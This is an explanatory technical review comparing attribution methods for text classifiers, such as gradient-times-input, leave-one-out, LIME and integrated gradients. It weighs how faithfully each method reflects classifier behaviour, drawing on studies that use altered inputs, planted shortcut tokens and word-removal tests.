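*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of interventions, such as masking words, if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training included inputs altered in that way.

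Agreement can also be misleading when two methods share an error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features inside a language model and compares the scores with the effects of changing those features directly. In its linear setting, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same results. Across 116 features, their scores correlated at only 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. These features were not words, but the result shows that two methods can agree perfectly and still predict effects poorly.

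Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which they can't verify. They recommend it only alongside other tests. Agreement with leave-one-out is more informative than agreement in general, because leave-one-out directly measures the effect of each removal. A close match shows only that gradient-times-input predicts single removals well.

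### Do altered texts give misleading scores?

Leave-one-out measures exactly how the classifier responds to an altered text, but that text may be unlike anything in the training data. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive but "It's a ." as negative. Regardless of their meaning, many words in a positive review would then seem important, and many in a negative review would seem irrelevant.

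Their solution is to replace the word with alternatives from a language model and average the outputs:

$$a_i=f(x)-\sum_v P(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{i\to v}).$$

Here $P(v\mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability BERT gives to word $v$ in the gap at position $i$, and $x_{i\to v}$ is the text with $v$ in that position. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the replacement method gave "forced" a high score. The classifier still labelled the review negative when "cold" replaced "forced", but labelled it positive when "beautiful" or "warm" did.

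Harbecke and Alt compared these scores with those from other methods on RoBERTa classifiers. The average Pearson correlation with deletion scores was 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film-review sentences and 0.25 on grammaticality judgements. Across the three tasks, the average correlation was between −0.03 and 0.02 with gradient-times-input and between 0.15 and 0.35 with integrated gradients.

In a direct comparison on transformer classifiers, gradient-times-input and a perturbation score show no linear relationship. In the example review, the largest gradient-times-input score was 0.00011, while deleting a word could change the probability by as much as 1. Saturation and LayerNorm could each produce gradient-times-input scores this small. The correlations don't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

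Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a different objection. For a given trained model, replacing the word certainly caused the output to change. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on its random starting weights and other arbitrary choices. They call explanations based on such responses "socially misaligned".

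Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the only word always produces the same input, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give a word a 0.6 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token 0.9 and the other 0.1. The word's leave-one-out score is then −0.3 in the first run and 0.5 in the second.

Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. It doesn't help explain an already-trained classifier, because the extra training produces a different model.

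How serious the problem is depends on how many words are missing. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on altered texts:

| Change to the text | Film-review sentences | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

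A classifier that labelled every broken sentence negative would be right only about half the time, so the extreme case that Harbecke and Alt imagine doesn't describe these models. On sentence pairs, a fluent replacement reduced accuracy as much as a deletion did, which suggests that the loss came from missing information rather than bad grammar. These results don't fully answer Hase and colleagues, though, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. Leave-one-out scores also depend on smaller changes in probability, which could still vary from one training run to another.

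Fluent replacements also have a weakness, because they give a predictable word a score near zero however much the model relies on it. The method of Shilpika and colleagues has the same problem. In "hot air balloons", for example, BERT can predict "hot" from the other words with a probability of 0.9997. Pham and colleagues found that scores for such words stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's last layer.

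They also tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring 10% of words from every text and retraining the classifier, so that it was used to the gaps. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with replacement scores, compared with 89.2% when they removed random words. Deletion scores were therefore slightly better at finding informative words. When they removed 20% or 30% of words, the difference was not statistically significant.

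### Do fluent rewrites improve LIME?

The case for fluent text is stronger for LIME, because the altered copies it uses are missing many words. When Pham and colleagues filled those gaps with BERT's predictions, LIME's scores did slightly better in retraining tests but agreed slightly less with the words that people had highlighted.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to fill the gaps left by masking. The model writes 20 versions of each text, keeping the unmasked words unchanged. Half are meant to preserve the predicted class and half to change it. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that BERT had classified correctly, and compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked.

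The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give an area of 0.5. The second row is calculated from the first, since reversing the sign of every score turns an area of $A$ into $1-A$.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
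| LIME with signs reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM beat LIME on all three datasets, but LIME scored suspiciously far below chance on two of them. With its signs reversed, LIME would have beaten LIME-LLM on both. LIME may have been explaining the wrong class, because the software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In the grammar dataset, class 1 means "acceptable", but every test sentence was unacceptable. The film review test set was balanced between positive and negative, so the same error would roughly cancel out, and LIME's score there is indeed close to chance.

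Even a real gain on this test would show only that the explanations look more plausible to people. LIME-LLM is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model has learned which replacements would change a sentence's meaning. Its scores could therefore match human judgement partly because of what the language model has learned, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

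### Tests with planted answers

Bastings and colleagues avoided relying on human judgement by planting shortcuts in the training data. They added special tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, whose labels then followed one of three rules:

- Single token: one of two tokens determines the label.
- Token in context: that token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
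- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts, so that one token alone wouldn't be a reliable clue.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these BERT and LSTM models were all at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

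The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first (for the first rule) or in its top two (for the others). The figures are averages over two film-review datasets and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | BERT: single token | In context | Ordered pair | LSTM: single token | In context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input (dot product) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
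| Length of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

When gradient-times-input and LIME disagree about BERT, these results favour LIME. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input was as good as LIME with single tokens and better with ordered pairs. But on long film reviews with the context rule, a reader had to go through an average of 212 words of its ranking to find both planted tokens, compared with 161 for a random ranking. Gradient-times-input must often have put one of the two near the bottom.

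The length of the plain gradient picked out the planted tokens almost perfectly on BERT but unreliably on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient-times-input uses the same gradients and did much worse. LayerNorm may have contributed, because it makes the gradient larger for short vectors. The planted tokens would therefore have stood out if their newly added vectors were shorter than those of ordinary words. In that case, the near-perfect result might not carry over to ordinary words.

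The BERT results also show that two methods can agree without being faithful. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient-times-input in all nine tests, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps and whether it explained the logit or the probability. Both methods missed more than half of the planted tokens on average.

LayerNorm can explain why integrated gradients ranks the words exactly as gradient-times-input does. As all the vectors shrink together before a LayerNorm, the gradients at all the words grow by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

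LIME's precision depended on the number of altered copies it used and how tokens were removed. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, its precision for single tokens in the toxicity data fell from 1.00 to 0.67. For the context rule on short film-review sentences, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues point out that the unknown-word token occurred during training on the classification task, while the mask token didn't. This supports the view that removal scores are more reliable when training included the altered inputs.

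A planted token may be redundant if the rest of the review already supports the same label, but Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label. Jukić and colleagues raise a more serious limitation. The right answer is known only for the few planted tokens, so the test can't show whether a method ranks the other words correctly. The results also come from a single training run per model.

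More recent research also looks for shortcuts inside the network, as in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a mechanistic study of text classifiers.

### Tests that remove the top words

Without planted answers, the usual test is to remove the highest-scoring words and see how quickly the classifier fails. This tends to favour methods that remove words in the same way as the test does. The two removal tests by Pham and colleagues, described earlier, show the bias when they include replacement scores (lower is better):

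| Data and test | Deletion scores | Replacement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, words deleted | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Film-review sentences, words replaced by BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Sentence pairs, words deleted | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Sentence pairs, words replaced by BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scored best on the test that matched it, so an earlier study that used only the replacement test had wrongly concluded that replacement scores were better.

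The diagnostic study by Atanasova and colleagues measures faithfulness by masking words, so it would seem likely to favour occlusion and LIME. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest scores first, and calculated the area under the resulting performance curve. The table gives their results for BERT, and lower is again better.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
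|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean (same ranking as the dot product) | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient-times-input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Length of the plain gradient | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |

Occlusion did not visibly benefit from the test, perhaps because it set word vectors to zero while the test used mask tokens. On long film reviews, no method clearly did better than ranking the words at random.

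Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most faithful, but this holds for only some versions. The version of gradient-times-input that estimates the effect of removal did no better than occlusion. The two length-based scores, which have no sign, did well on the shorter texts, so how a method treats signs may matter more here than whether it uses gradients.

On BERT, this study and the planted-token test agree that length works better than the dot product. On LSTMs, they conflict. Atanasova and colleagues got a better score on sentence pairs with length (38.0) than with the mean (49.5), but the dot product found planted tokens more reliably. Their test favors methods that find many words whose joint removal hurts performance, while the planted-token test favors methods that find one or two decisive tokens.

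Atanasova and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence. Shapley-value sampling, LIME and occlusion did best, as the researchers expected, because these methods compute their scores from changes in confidence. The advantage was small for BERT on sentence pairs, where the average error was 0.071 for Shapley-value sampling, 0.074 for occlusion and about 0.078 for the gradient methods.

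### Which question does each score answer?

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Length of the plain gradient | How sensitive is the output to small changes in this word's vector? |
| Gradient-times-input | How fast does the output start to fall as this word's vector shrinks? |
| Leave-one-out | How far does the output fall if only this word goes? |
| Leave-one-out with fluent replacements | How does this word's effect differ from that of the words likely to stand in its place? |
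| LIME | How much does this word matter on average when many other words are missing too? |
| Integrated gradients | What is this word's share of the total change as all the words grow from the baseline together? |

The developer who found "eastwood" in the explanations wants to know whether a different name would change the prediction. Leave-one-out with fluent replacements comes closest to answering this, but BERT's replacements may not be names. Putting other names into the same sentence and rerunning the classifier would be more direct.
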